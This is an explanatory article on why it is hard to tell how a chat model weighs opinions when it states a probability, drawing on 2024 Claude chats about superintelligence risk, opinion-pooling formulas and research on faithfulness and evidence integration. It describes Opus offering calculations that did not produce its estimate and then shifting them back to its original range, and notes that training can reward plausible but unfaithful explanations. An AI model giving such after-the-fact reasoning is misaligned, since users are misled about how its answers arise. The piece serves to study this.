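# Why it is hard to explain how a language model weighs opinions, and what prompting can reveal about its reasoning

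## What happens when a chat model is asked for a probability?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models trained further as assistants. People use them for facts, code and judgments on questions where experts disagree. When a user asks how likely something is, a chat model will usually give a probability and some reasons for it. The reply reads as though someone had gathered opinions, weighed them and reported the result, but it is hard to find out whether the computation behind it did anything similar.

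The danger from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is a good test case because opinion on it is so divided. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Language models' answers vary far less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared 241 current models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same survey question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% for the researchers and from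 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, whose median was 10%.

### Some answers from 2024

In 2024, users of two internet forums posted conversations in which they had asked Claude a question of this kind. The models, Claude Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus, are long out of date. A handful of chats can only illustrate the puzzle, but these do so compactly.

One user asked Sonnet how likely it was that a future superintelligence would harm humanity if people did not radically change their priorities. Sonnet answered 30–50%, based on the views of "Eliezer Yudkowsky and others", and then listed five considerations, such as the difficulty of the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). Yudkowsky, a writer, has argued for many years that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, which implies a higher probability than Sonnet gave. The user posted only part of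 the session, so Yudkowsky's name may have come up earlier. When the same user asked the same question in a new session, Claude gave no number.

Another user asked Opus the question three times. Each answer began with 30–40%, but the reasons changed. In the first run, Opus weighed the danger of misaligned goals against existing safety efforts. In the second, it cited an arms race between nations and companies, then the unexpected behaviour of existing systems. The third run broke off early. The user then asked for a calculation that would give a precise number between 30% and 40%. Opus multiplied the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, the chance of harm if precautions are insufficient, and the chance that they are insufficient. When the user asked whether these inputs were "somewhat vibes based", Opus agreed and produced a second version of the calculation. In a third conversation,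 on the other forum, Opus also began with 30–40%, then broke the estimate into four factors with a low and a high case.

| Calculation by Opus | Factors | Product |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.336 |
| After the user's challenge | 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.342 |
| Four factors, low case | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.147 |
| Four factors, high case | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.265 |

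The multiplication is right in every row, but the choice of factors is less reassuring. When the user challenged the first version, they singled out the implied one-in-five chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Opus raised the chance that someone does from 0.8 to 0.95, which alone would have raised the answer to 39.9%. But it also lowered the chance of insufficient precautions from 0.7 to 0.6, and the two changes almost cancelled out.

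The four-factor version has a bigger problem. Between the low and high cases, Opus raised the chance of inadequate safety measures from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance that an unaligned system overpowers humanity's defences from 0.7 to 0.9, with no note of either change. This gave a range of 15–27%, which Opus then "expanded" to 30–40% to allow for uncertainty and unknown factors. But the new range lies entirely above the old one, whereas an expanded range would contain it. Unknown factors might just as well lower the risk, and Opus's answer included no argument that they raise it.

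The two breakdowns also disagree because the result depends heavily on how many stages the calculation has. Each further stage with a moderate-sounding probability lowers the product. Three factors of about 0.7 multiply to 0.34, and four multiply to 0.24.

### How the model produces the digits

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. To write each token, it performs one forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new ones. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one position draw on those at earlier positions, but not later ones.

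At the end of the pass, as *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) sets out in its preliminaries, the model converts the final list of activations into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks one token, usually by sampling, which is a random draw in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the next pass begins.

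A model often needs several passes to write a number. In some models, including the Llama 2 model that Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, each digit is a separate token. The chance that such a model writes "35" is the chance of "3" multiplied by the chance of "5" given that "3" came first. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that the model produces a whole distribution of alternatives for each digit, but the written answer shows only the digit that came up.

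Sampling explains why a second run of the same prompt reads differently. It also limits what three matching runs can prove. If the opening "30–40%" had a probability of 0.7, it would appear in all three runs about a third of the time. A model that writes only multiples of ten also has few ranges to choose from, which makes chance matches more likely.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, as Anthropic describes it for Claude's underlying model, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text from the words before it. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress in *The Persona Selection Model* that much of the first stage survives the second, and that the reply is still a sampled continuation of the dialogue from the start of the assistant's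 turn. Neither stage sets up a list of opinions with a weight for each. If Yudkowsky's views affected a number in 2024, they did so through the earlier text of the conversation or through the model's parameters, which training on countless documents had adjusted.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and each forward pass for the answer can draw on that text. The 2024 Opus replies gave the number without any such reasoning, after only an opening clause about the model's knowledge cutoff.

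### Token probability, stated probability and calibration

"The model's probability" can mean at least three different things, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish them using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If a model has to complete the sentence "The coin landed on", the probability of the token "heads" should match how often people write that, which need not be 60%. If the model has to predict the next toss, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, so the token's probability should be close to 1. If the user asks for the chance of heads, the model should write "60%" with near certainty, and this is the only case in which the reply describes the coin.

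The same holds for superintelligence. A token probability is the chance that a particular piece of text comes next. The stated probability is the number that the model writes. Suppose that after "0." the digit 3 has a token probability of 0.6, the digit 4 has 0.3 and the digit 2 has 0.1. Then 0.6 is only the chance that a 3 appears in the reply. Researchers can combine the digits into an average stated value, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula

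*c* = Σ P(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05),

with *d* running from 0 to 9 and each digit standing for the middle of its interval. Here *c* comes to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.37. That is a better summary of what the model tends to write than a single draw would be. It is still a summary of what the model tends to write.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Measuring calibration therefore requires a set of statements whose outcomes are known. The evidence on how well calibrated chat models are is mixed, and it depends on what the probability is about.

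Much of the research concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given age and sex would die, then stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they were too cautious, averaging 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model from the same family as those in the 2024 chats, did worst on this set, with an average confidence of 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%. Every confidence it stated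 there was a multiple of 5%.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. Studies disagree about which are usually better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces some of this disagreement to the method of measurement, which can change the ranking even when the model's answers stay the same.

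A chat model's stated probability can be informative, although a sceptic might call it just more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people voice confidence, but not how reliable those people turn out to be. This seems largely fair as a description of pretraining. Even so, in the life-table test the stated confidence of the five reasoning models correlated at 0.94 with the true chance, on average, against 0.48 for the other six. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected probabilities for football results and found that the forecasts broadly matched how often each result occurred, with no consistent bias.

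AI systems now match or beat the best people at forecasting in general. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several systems as equal to superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Most of the leading entries are specialised systems that search for evidence and combine several models, which is very different from a chat model answering without preparation.

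The question in the 2024 chats, "How likely is it that superintelligence harms humanity, if priorities do not change?", is conditional, long-range and about AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists all three among the types of question to which AI forecasters' success may not carry over. In a test about a year before that article appeared, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and it did. A good record on elections and football is therefore weak evidence that a figure of 30–40% for catastrophe is accurate, and nobody can score that figure directly.

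### The order of the number and the reasons

Each forward pass can use only earlier text, so reasons that a model writes after a number cannot have caused that number in that reply. All the Opus replies open with the range, so the written mention of an arms race in the second run cannot be why that run began with 30–40%. The activations that led to the first digit may already have carried something about arms races, which the later sentences may spell out, but the reply itself gives no way to check. Sonnet named Yudkowsky before giving its figure, so the name could have influenced the figure, unlike the five considerations that came afterward.

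The calculations came later still, when the earlier number was already in the conversation. The user had even specified the range for the first calculation, so its product of 33.6% does not independently confirm 30–40%. Michael and colleagues found a related effect in their own experiment. Once a model's reasoning contained a phrase such as "the answer should be: C", the token probabilities for the final choice were strongly biased by it, which undermined a comparison they had planned. The four-factor chat is the most telling of the three conversations because its calculation did not match the estimate. If the factors had produced the estimate, the reply would have ended at 15–27%, but it returned to its original number.

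One possible explanation for why the number stayed the same while the reasons changed is that the number came first. Training may have made "30–40%" a likely continuation of this question, perhaps because it sounds serious without sounding extreme, and Opus then wrote plausible reasons to support it. This fits well with how the calculations kept returning to that range.

On the other reading, the reasons Opus gave were real but incomplete. It may have drawn on the same considerations each time, all of which affected the activations together before it produced the first digit. A short reply has room for only a few of them, and sampling picked a different few each time. Similarly, someone who has thought about a question for years may give the same estimate on two occasions but mention different arguments, without making up either set.

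Kauk's much larger set of current models shows a similar pattern and leaves the same choice open. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings and asked for the probability, then the most likely cause of the catastrophe, then a brief explanation. In 28% of the combinations of model and setting, the named cause changed between runs. Reruns of the same model at the same setting also accounted for a little under half of the variation among individual probability answers. Surveys, experts or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the common figure of about 10% probably echoes published polls and other human writing, as shaped by later training.

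More reasoning before the answer barely changed the estimate. On the first reading, this is because the model more or less recalled the figure, and on the second, because the considerations had already influenced the estimate before the model wrote any of them down. However, the upper end of the models' 90% intervals was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium, so the written reasoning may have had some effect on the answer as a whole.

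A model's activations can show more than its replies. A probe is a simple statistical model, such as the linear or logistic regression in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), trained to estimate some quantity from activations. Piskorz and colleagues trained somewhat larger probes on Llama 2's activations at the end of a series of numbers, before the model had written any digit of its forecast for the next one. The probes identified the forecast's order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, they predicted the model's forecast with a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.065 for the best simple guess, the average of the series. Llama 2 is an old model, and it was continuing number series rather than weighing opinions, but the result shows that activations can contain much of the information about a number before the model writes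 its first digit. Both readings allow for that, since neither explains where the number came from.

To learn what a number depends on, researchers have to change something. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes two ways to do this inside the model. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during a forward pass, to see how the output shifts. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on a slightly different input, to see whether the first output comes back. Users without access to the activations can run a cruder test by adding or removing one consideration in the prompt and leaving everything else alone. The number should change if it was based on the considerations, and stay roughly the same if it was just the usual continuation of the question. The users in 2024 mostly reran the same prompt or argued with the reply, so their transcripts don't show which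 explanation is right. Even when the number does change, how far it should have changed depends on which formula for combining opinions one takes as the standard.

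## What would count as explaining how the opinions were weighed?

Statisticians and philosophers have proposed many formulas for combining opinions. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the proposals made by then. These formulas show what explicit weighing looks like, with a definite weight for every source, though nobody designed them to describe language models.

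As a running example, suppose that three experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 5%, 20% and 60%.

### Averaging the opinions

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If expert *i* gives the probability *p*ᵢ and has the weight *w*ᵢ, the combined probability is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give 28.3%.

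The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and the log-odds *L* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The combined log-odds are

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃.

The three experts' log-odds are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41. With equal weights, the average is −1.31, which converts back to a probability of 21.3%.

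The log-odds scale stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, an expert who gives a very low probability therefore has a large effect on the logarithmic pool but little effect on the linear pool. If the most optimistic expert said 0.5% instead of 5%, the linear pool would fall only from 28.3% to 26.8%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 21.3% to 11.0%. The logarithmic pool has also typically done better on real data.

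Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the appropriate formula depends on the information behind the opinions. They think the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure, because the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, so nobody can manipulate it by adding other questions to the agenda. But they don't think it makes good use of the experts' information. For example, the result depends on whether the experts update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose all three experts learn a fact that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, so each should triple their odds. If they triple their odds and then take the linear average, the result is 46.1%. If they average first and then triple the odds, it is 54.3%. The logarithmic pool gives 44.8% either way. Dietrich and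 List consider the logarithmic pool justified when the experts share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it.

### Treating the opinions as evidence

An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme opinion, which is a problem when the experts have separate evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident that a dosage is right, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 96%. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the agreement should raise it. The paper proposes multiplying the doctors' odds, which gives 99.9%.

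The reasoning behind this rule is Bayesian. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out a theory of expert advice on this basis, in which an expert's opinion is a piece of evidence like any other. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × P(reports | event) / P(reports | no event).

The fraction on the right is very hard to work out, because it requires estimating how likely the experts would be to give these particular numbers if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that even with only two yes-or-no questions and two peers who answer in multiples of 10%, a full treatment has to cover more than 300,000 combinations.

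There is a shortcut if everyone starts from the same probability, with log-odds *L*₀, and the experts then go off and gather separate evidence. How far each expert has moved from the starting point measures the strength of that expert's evidence, and the movements add up:

*L* = *L*₀ + (*L*₁ − *L*₀) + (*L*₂ − *L*₀) + (*L*₃ − *L*₀).

The result depends enormously on where everyone started.

| Shared starting probability | Result after hearing 5%, 20% and 60% |
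|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 61.5% |

Someone who started at 50% should treat the 5% and the 20% as evidence against the catastrophe, while someone who started at 10% should treat the 20% and the 60% as evidence for it. A model that updated perfectly on the three opinions could therefore write almost any number, depending on its starting estimate, which its reply might not include.

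Experts on a subject like superintelligence share much of their evidence, because they have read many of the same papers and each other's work. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects on similar grounds to a multiplicative rule from Morris, which does not allow for dependence between people's assessments. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that AI advisers with similar errors can be unanimous and wrong more often than independent ones.

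Easwaran and colleagues suggest multiplying each expert's contribution by a weight. If five partly dependent experts are worth only three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5. They don't claim to have a general formula for setting these weights. In the running example, if the three experts are together worth only one independent source, each movement away from *L*₀ gets a weight of 1/3. The starting point then cancels out and the result is 21.3%, the same as the logarithmic pool. Most real cases lie between complete overlap and none. The statistician Satopää and colleagues model these cases and show how far to push an average forecast towards 0 or 1, given how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

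A weight is a share of a fixed total in the two pools, but a multiplier in the Bayesian formula, where the weights can add up to anything. A single weight can even exceed 1, which can leave someone more confident than the expert they are listening to. For example, someone at 50% who gives a weight of 2 to an expert at 80% ends up at 94%.

### What a single answer leaves open

Now suppose that a model reads the three opinions and writes "30%". Many different weighings lead there.

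| How the model might reach 30% | Weights of the experts at 5%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|
| Linear pool, relying mostly on the middle expert | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| Linear pool, ignoring the middle expert | 0.545, 0, 0.455 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Bayesian formula, starting from 17.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remembered figure | none |

Even if we knew that the model used the linear pool, we couldn't work out the three weights from its answer. We would have only two equations, since the weights must add up to 1 and the result must be 30%. The middle expert's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.75. The most worried expert's weight would have to be between 0.25 and 0.455, assuming that 30% is exact. But a model that tends to give round numbers might have used equal weights, got 28.3% and written 30%. A model that didn't use the experts' estimates and repeated a familiar figure could also have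 answered 30%.

Changing an opinion distinguishes some of these possibilities. If the middle expert says 40% instead of 20%, the linear weights in the top row give 45%, while the weights in the row below still give 30%. An opinion's effective weight is how far the answer moves when that opinion changes and everything else stays fixed. If the middle expert's effective weight is zero, the model could be weighing the other two opinions, or it could be giving a remembered figure that doesn't depend on any of them. Telling these apart would require changing the other two opinions as well.

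How much each opinion appears to count depends on the scale used to measure its effect. If a system uses the logarithmic pool with equal weights, raising the lowest opinion from 5% to 25% lifts its answer from 21.3% to 33.3%, but raising the middle one from 20% to 40% lifts it only to 27.3%. Someone who measured both effects in percentage points would conclude that the lowest opinion counts twice as much as the middle one. In log-odds, the answer moves by a third of the change in the opinion in both cases, which correctly shows that the weights are equal.

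### Opinions in the prompt and opinions from training

All these formulas start from a list of opinions. A user who puts three forecasts into a prompt has such a list and can edit one forecast without changing the others.

Training produces no such list. A model that learned from Yudkowsky's essays also learned from people who quoted, summarised and attacked them, and the parameters that encode his views are also used for unrelated topics. In principle, the effective weight of Yudkowsky's absorbed opinion could be measured by training a second model without his writings and comparing the two models' answers. But the result could depend on whether replies to him and news stories about him were removed too, and retraining a large model for every source would be extremely expensive. Telling the existing model to ignore Yudkowsky can't replace retraining, because the parameters stay the same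 and the prompt now contains his name.

An opinion supplied in the prompt can also be one the model absorbed in training. If a prompt quotes Hinton's estimate, the model has probably seen that estimate many times in training, and its leaning before it reads the prompt may already reflect it. A good Bayesian would not count the estimate again as new evidence. Easwaran and colleagues find that their own rule, applied without adjustment, also double-counts. If several people update on the same evidence and then on each other's opinions, the rule counts that evidence once for each person. Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by inventing unnamed experts, though a model may treat real, famous experts differently.

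### Rules, computations and justifications

Someone who asks how a model weighed the opinions may want a rule that predicts its answers, such as "the logarithmic pool with equal weights". They may want to know which activations represented each opinion and which operations the model used to combine them. Or they may want a justification, meaning reasons that would persuade a sensible person that 30% is a good estimate.

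An explanation can easily provide one of these without the others. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. "It returns the sum" is a correct rule. To compute the sum, the model combines components that do addition with others that work like a lookup table, for instance for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. Adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens would justify the answer, but it would be an incomplete description of the computation because it leaves out the lookup table.

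Similarly, a model might justify its 30% by writing that it started from the middle expert's estimate and moved up a little because one expert was much more worried. This sounds sensible and fits the linear weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. But the reader could not tell from the reply whether the model's effective weights were instead 0.545, 0 and 0.455, in which case the middle expert had no influence.

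Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's answer. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness just by reading it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

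An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers. But they would not show which words the model had relied on.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an aim of the explainer. People explain things to teach, check someone's understanding or assign blame, but also to justify themselves and persuade. Later training pushes a chat model's explanations towards persuasion, because it can reward plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful.

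When a model weighs opinions, one can test at least part of its explanation's faithfulness by comparing the stated weight, which is how much the model says an opinion counted, with the effective weight. If a model writes that the middle expert mattered most, but its answer stays the same whatever that expert thinks, the statement is unfaithful. If the two weights agree, the statement is accurate about the model's input-output rule, although it may still misdescribe the steps by which the model reached its answer.

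Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring a faithful explanation to also be good reasoning. That seems wrong for this purpose. If a model ignored the middle expert for no good reason and reported this, the explanation would fail their standard even though it is what a user would want to know. Their other requirements are more helpful. A stated reason is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged, and an explanation should include all the relevant causes. A reply that mentions only the middle expert is incomplete if the most worried expert also affected the answer.

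An explanation shouldn't have to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail in some cases. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend judging faithfulness by degree instead. If the effective weight is 0.75, a stated weight of 0.7 is slightly wrong but far more informative than 0.1.

### Whether the network contains a weight

Suppose tests show that a model's answers follow the logarithmic pool, with a weight of 0.4 for expert B. No single part of the network may hold that weight, because B's opinion can affect the answer by several routes. One part of the network might copy B's number, another might represent that B is more worried than A, and a later layer might moderate extreme answers. If these routes contribute 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 to the effect of B's opinion, the total is 0.4, but no component has that value. The weight may also vary, since a model could respond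 more strongly to B when A agrees.

Different steps can also produce the same rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes the logarithmic pool both as an average of log-odds and as a geometric mean of odds. For the three experts, the second method multiplies the odds of 1/19, 1/4 and 3/2 and takes the cube root. The result is odds of 0.27, or 21.3% again, but no step calculates a logarithm or multiplies an opinion by a third. A table of precomputed answers would give 21.3% too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models with the same predictions must reason the same way. These examples show that the assumption is not always true.

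Looking inside the network does not always produce a unique explanation either. Researchers often search for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and in which a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When the search started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the network's computation perfectly by the standard causal test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which follows up this work, found that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same thing.

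An input-output rule can still be true, because it only describes what the model would write if the opinions were different. Similarly, a demand curve can correctly predict how sales will respond to a price rise, even though no shopper has the curve in mind. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) presents one law for how outside evidence shifts a model's answers and uses separate experiments to trace the path the evidence takes inside the model.

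A rule for how the model weighs opinions has to predict its answers to new combinations of opinions, and these have to be varied enough that rival rules predict different answers. Expert estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% wouldn't distinguish the linear pool from the logarithmic pool, because with equal weights both give exactly 50%.

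## How much weight do models give to opinions in the prompt?

An experimenter can directly measure the effective weight of an opinion in a prompt by editing it. Kawada and Kellis did something close to this in more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. Anyone can download these models' parameters, and the largest models have 70 billion of them. The problems cover eight domains, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics, and all have answers that a program can check. The "opinion" is usually a single proposed answer. This is very different from asking what three experts' views imply about superintelligence, but the study has the unusual advantage of measuring how far the model leaned towards each answer before anyone proposed it.

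### Answering, checking and using

One of the examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. Suppose a calculator tool reports 137. A quick check of the last digit would miss this error because the last digit is right, though it would catch 138.

Kawada and Kellis gave each problem to the models in three separate tasks. In the answering task, the model solved the problem unaided. In the checking task, it judged whether a proposed answer to the problem was correct. In the using task, it solved the problem after a tool or user had supplied the proposed answer.

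To find each model's initial leaning, the researchers used its token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write 137 when nobody had suggested it. They also sampled 48 unaided answers to each problem and identified the model's most common mistake. Models accepted this mistake much more often than other wrong answers that were about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. For the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, these rates were about 99% and 65%.

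The model was already more likely to make a familiar mistake, so a message proposing one needed less influence to make it the model's answer. The message may therefore not have had more influence than one proposing an unfamiliar mistake. Separating the message's influence from the mistake's initial probability requires a formula.

### Prior weight and tilt

Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives the answer *y* before it reads a message *e*, and let *p*(*y* | *e*) be the probability afterwards. Kawada and Kellis propose that

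*p*(*y* | *e*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + *a*) × exp(φ(*y*)),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The quantity φ, which they call the tilt, is the push that the message gives to the answer it proposes. It is zero for every other answer. The exponent 1 + *a* is the prior weight, which says how much of the model's initial leaning survives.

For a claim that is either true or false, the formula becomes simple in log-odds:

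new log-odds = (1 + *a*) × old log-odds + φ.

A Bayesian has a prior weight of 1 and just adds the tilt. If the prior weight is between 0 and 1, the message both pulls the initial leaning towards 50% and pushes the answer in the direction the message supports.

Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, and has a prior weight of 0.4. It is then given a supporting message with a tilt of 1.5. Multiplying −1.39 by 0.4 gives −0.55, or 36%. Adding 1.5 gives 0.95, or 72%. A Bayesian who gave the message the same tilt would reach only 53%. About a third of the model's rise comes from discounting its prior, and would have happened even if the message had a tilt of zero.

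An opposing message has a tilt of −1.5. With two messages, the formula applies to the original leaning and then again to the result.

| Messages, in order | Prior weight 0.4 | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Support | 72% | 53% |
| Support, support | 87% | 83% |
| Support, opposition | 25% | 20% |
| Opposition, support | 66% | 20% |

Support and opposition cancel out for the Bayesian, but the last message has more effect on the model because it counts in full and shrinks the effect of the one before. In the last row, the opposing message first lowers the probability to 11%, but the supporting message then reduces that leaning to 0.4 of its size.

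Under the formula, a model that starts at a probability of 20% also never goes above 92%, however many supporting messages of this kind it reads, because each message reduces the effect of all the earlier ones. A Bayesian who treated the messages as independent would approach 100%.

### The measured prior weights

Kawada and Kellis estimated the prior weight in arithmetic for nine of the models. For each problem, they proposed several wrong answers that the model had initially found plausible to varying degrees. They then plotted the final log-odds of each wrong answer, relative to the correct one, against its initial log-odds. The slope is the prior weight. A slope of 0.4 means that if one wrong answer starts one log-odds unit ahead of another, it ends up 0.4 units ahead.

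The slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, so every model discounted its initial leaning. The models discounted it more when the proposed answer came from a tool than when it came from the user. Prior weights ranged from 0 to 0.44 for a tool's output and from 0.30 to 0.85 for a sentence from the user. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its leaning when the answer came from the user and none of it when the answer came from a tool.

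A prior weight below 1 can be reasonable if users tend to make the same errors as the model. A wrong answer that the model is inclined to give is then also one that a mistaken user is likely to give, so a user's stating it is weaker evidence that it is right. A Bayesian who allowed for this would also produce a slope below 1. But the allowance should be larger for people than for calculators, which don't make human slips, and the models showed the opposite pattern. Shared errors therefore probably don't explain the whole discount.

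A model's prior weight varies by subject, so a value measured in one subject can't be assumed to hold in another. Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic problems. Across 51 further combinations of model and domain, the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Kawada and Kellis found that the particular pairing of model and domain accounted for the largest share of the variation in their formula's terms, between 49% and 80%. Finding out how a model treats opinions about AI risk would therefore require measuring it on that subject.

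The formula is also only approximate. In the formula, a message pushes up only the proposed answer, but in practice that answer received between 31% and 60% of the total push, and other answers received the rest. Kawada and Kellis regard the formula as exact for whether a model adopts the proposal and approximate for the rest of the distribution.

A wrong suggestion can sometimes help. In one comparison, a wrong suggestion close to the truth raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the model could almost never solve. On problems the model would have answered correctly 76.3% of the time, the same kind of suggestion lowered that share to 22.4%. The effect of an opinion therefore depends on what the model would have said without it, which a user usually doesn't see.

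### Agreement, order and repetition

Kawada and Kellis tested the formula's predictions about pairs of messages on 300 arithmetic problems per model, without fitting anything new. How far the later message moved the answer depended on the model's leaning after the earlier message, and hardly at all on its original leaning. This supports the step-by-step calculation in the worked example.

Two messages that agreed had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example, the first supporting message raises the log-odds by 2.33 and the second by only 0.93, a shortfall of 60%. The measured shortfalls ranged from 39% to 71%, and the predicted ones from 47% to 91%. The shortfall was smaller than predicted in seven of the nine models and larger in the two largest Llamas.

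A Bayesian would allow for a shortfall of this kind only when the sources share information, and would not weaken the earlier message because another one had arrived. The models did seem to detect the most obvious kind of overlap, since they largely ignored the repeat when the same tool message appeared twice, word for word. This gives little protection against double-counting, because two experts who have read the same papers will rarely use the same words.

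Later messages counted for more, but the effect was weaker than the formula predicts. Swapping the two messages changed the final log-odds by 0.08 to 0.44 per unit of difference between their tilts, whereas the prior weights implied 0.47 to 0.91. At the measured rates, the two orders in the worked example would end up roughly 6 to 32 percentage points apart instead of about 40. The reversal from 25% to 66% is also an extrapolation, because the test swapped a tool's report with a user's sentence rather than a supporter with an opponent. Order still had an effect, so it would be unwise to show a model several opinions in only one order.

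### Who holds the opinion

Wording changed the effect of a proposed answer even when the number stayed the same. All nine arithmetic models accepted the answer more often when users wrote "my calculator showed" it than when they wrote "I believe" it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Which tool the message named made little difference. As Kawada and Kellis point out, the model has only the text to go on, so anyone who can write the text can claim to have used a calculator.

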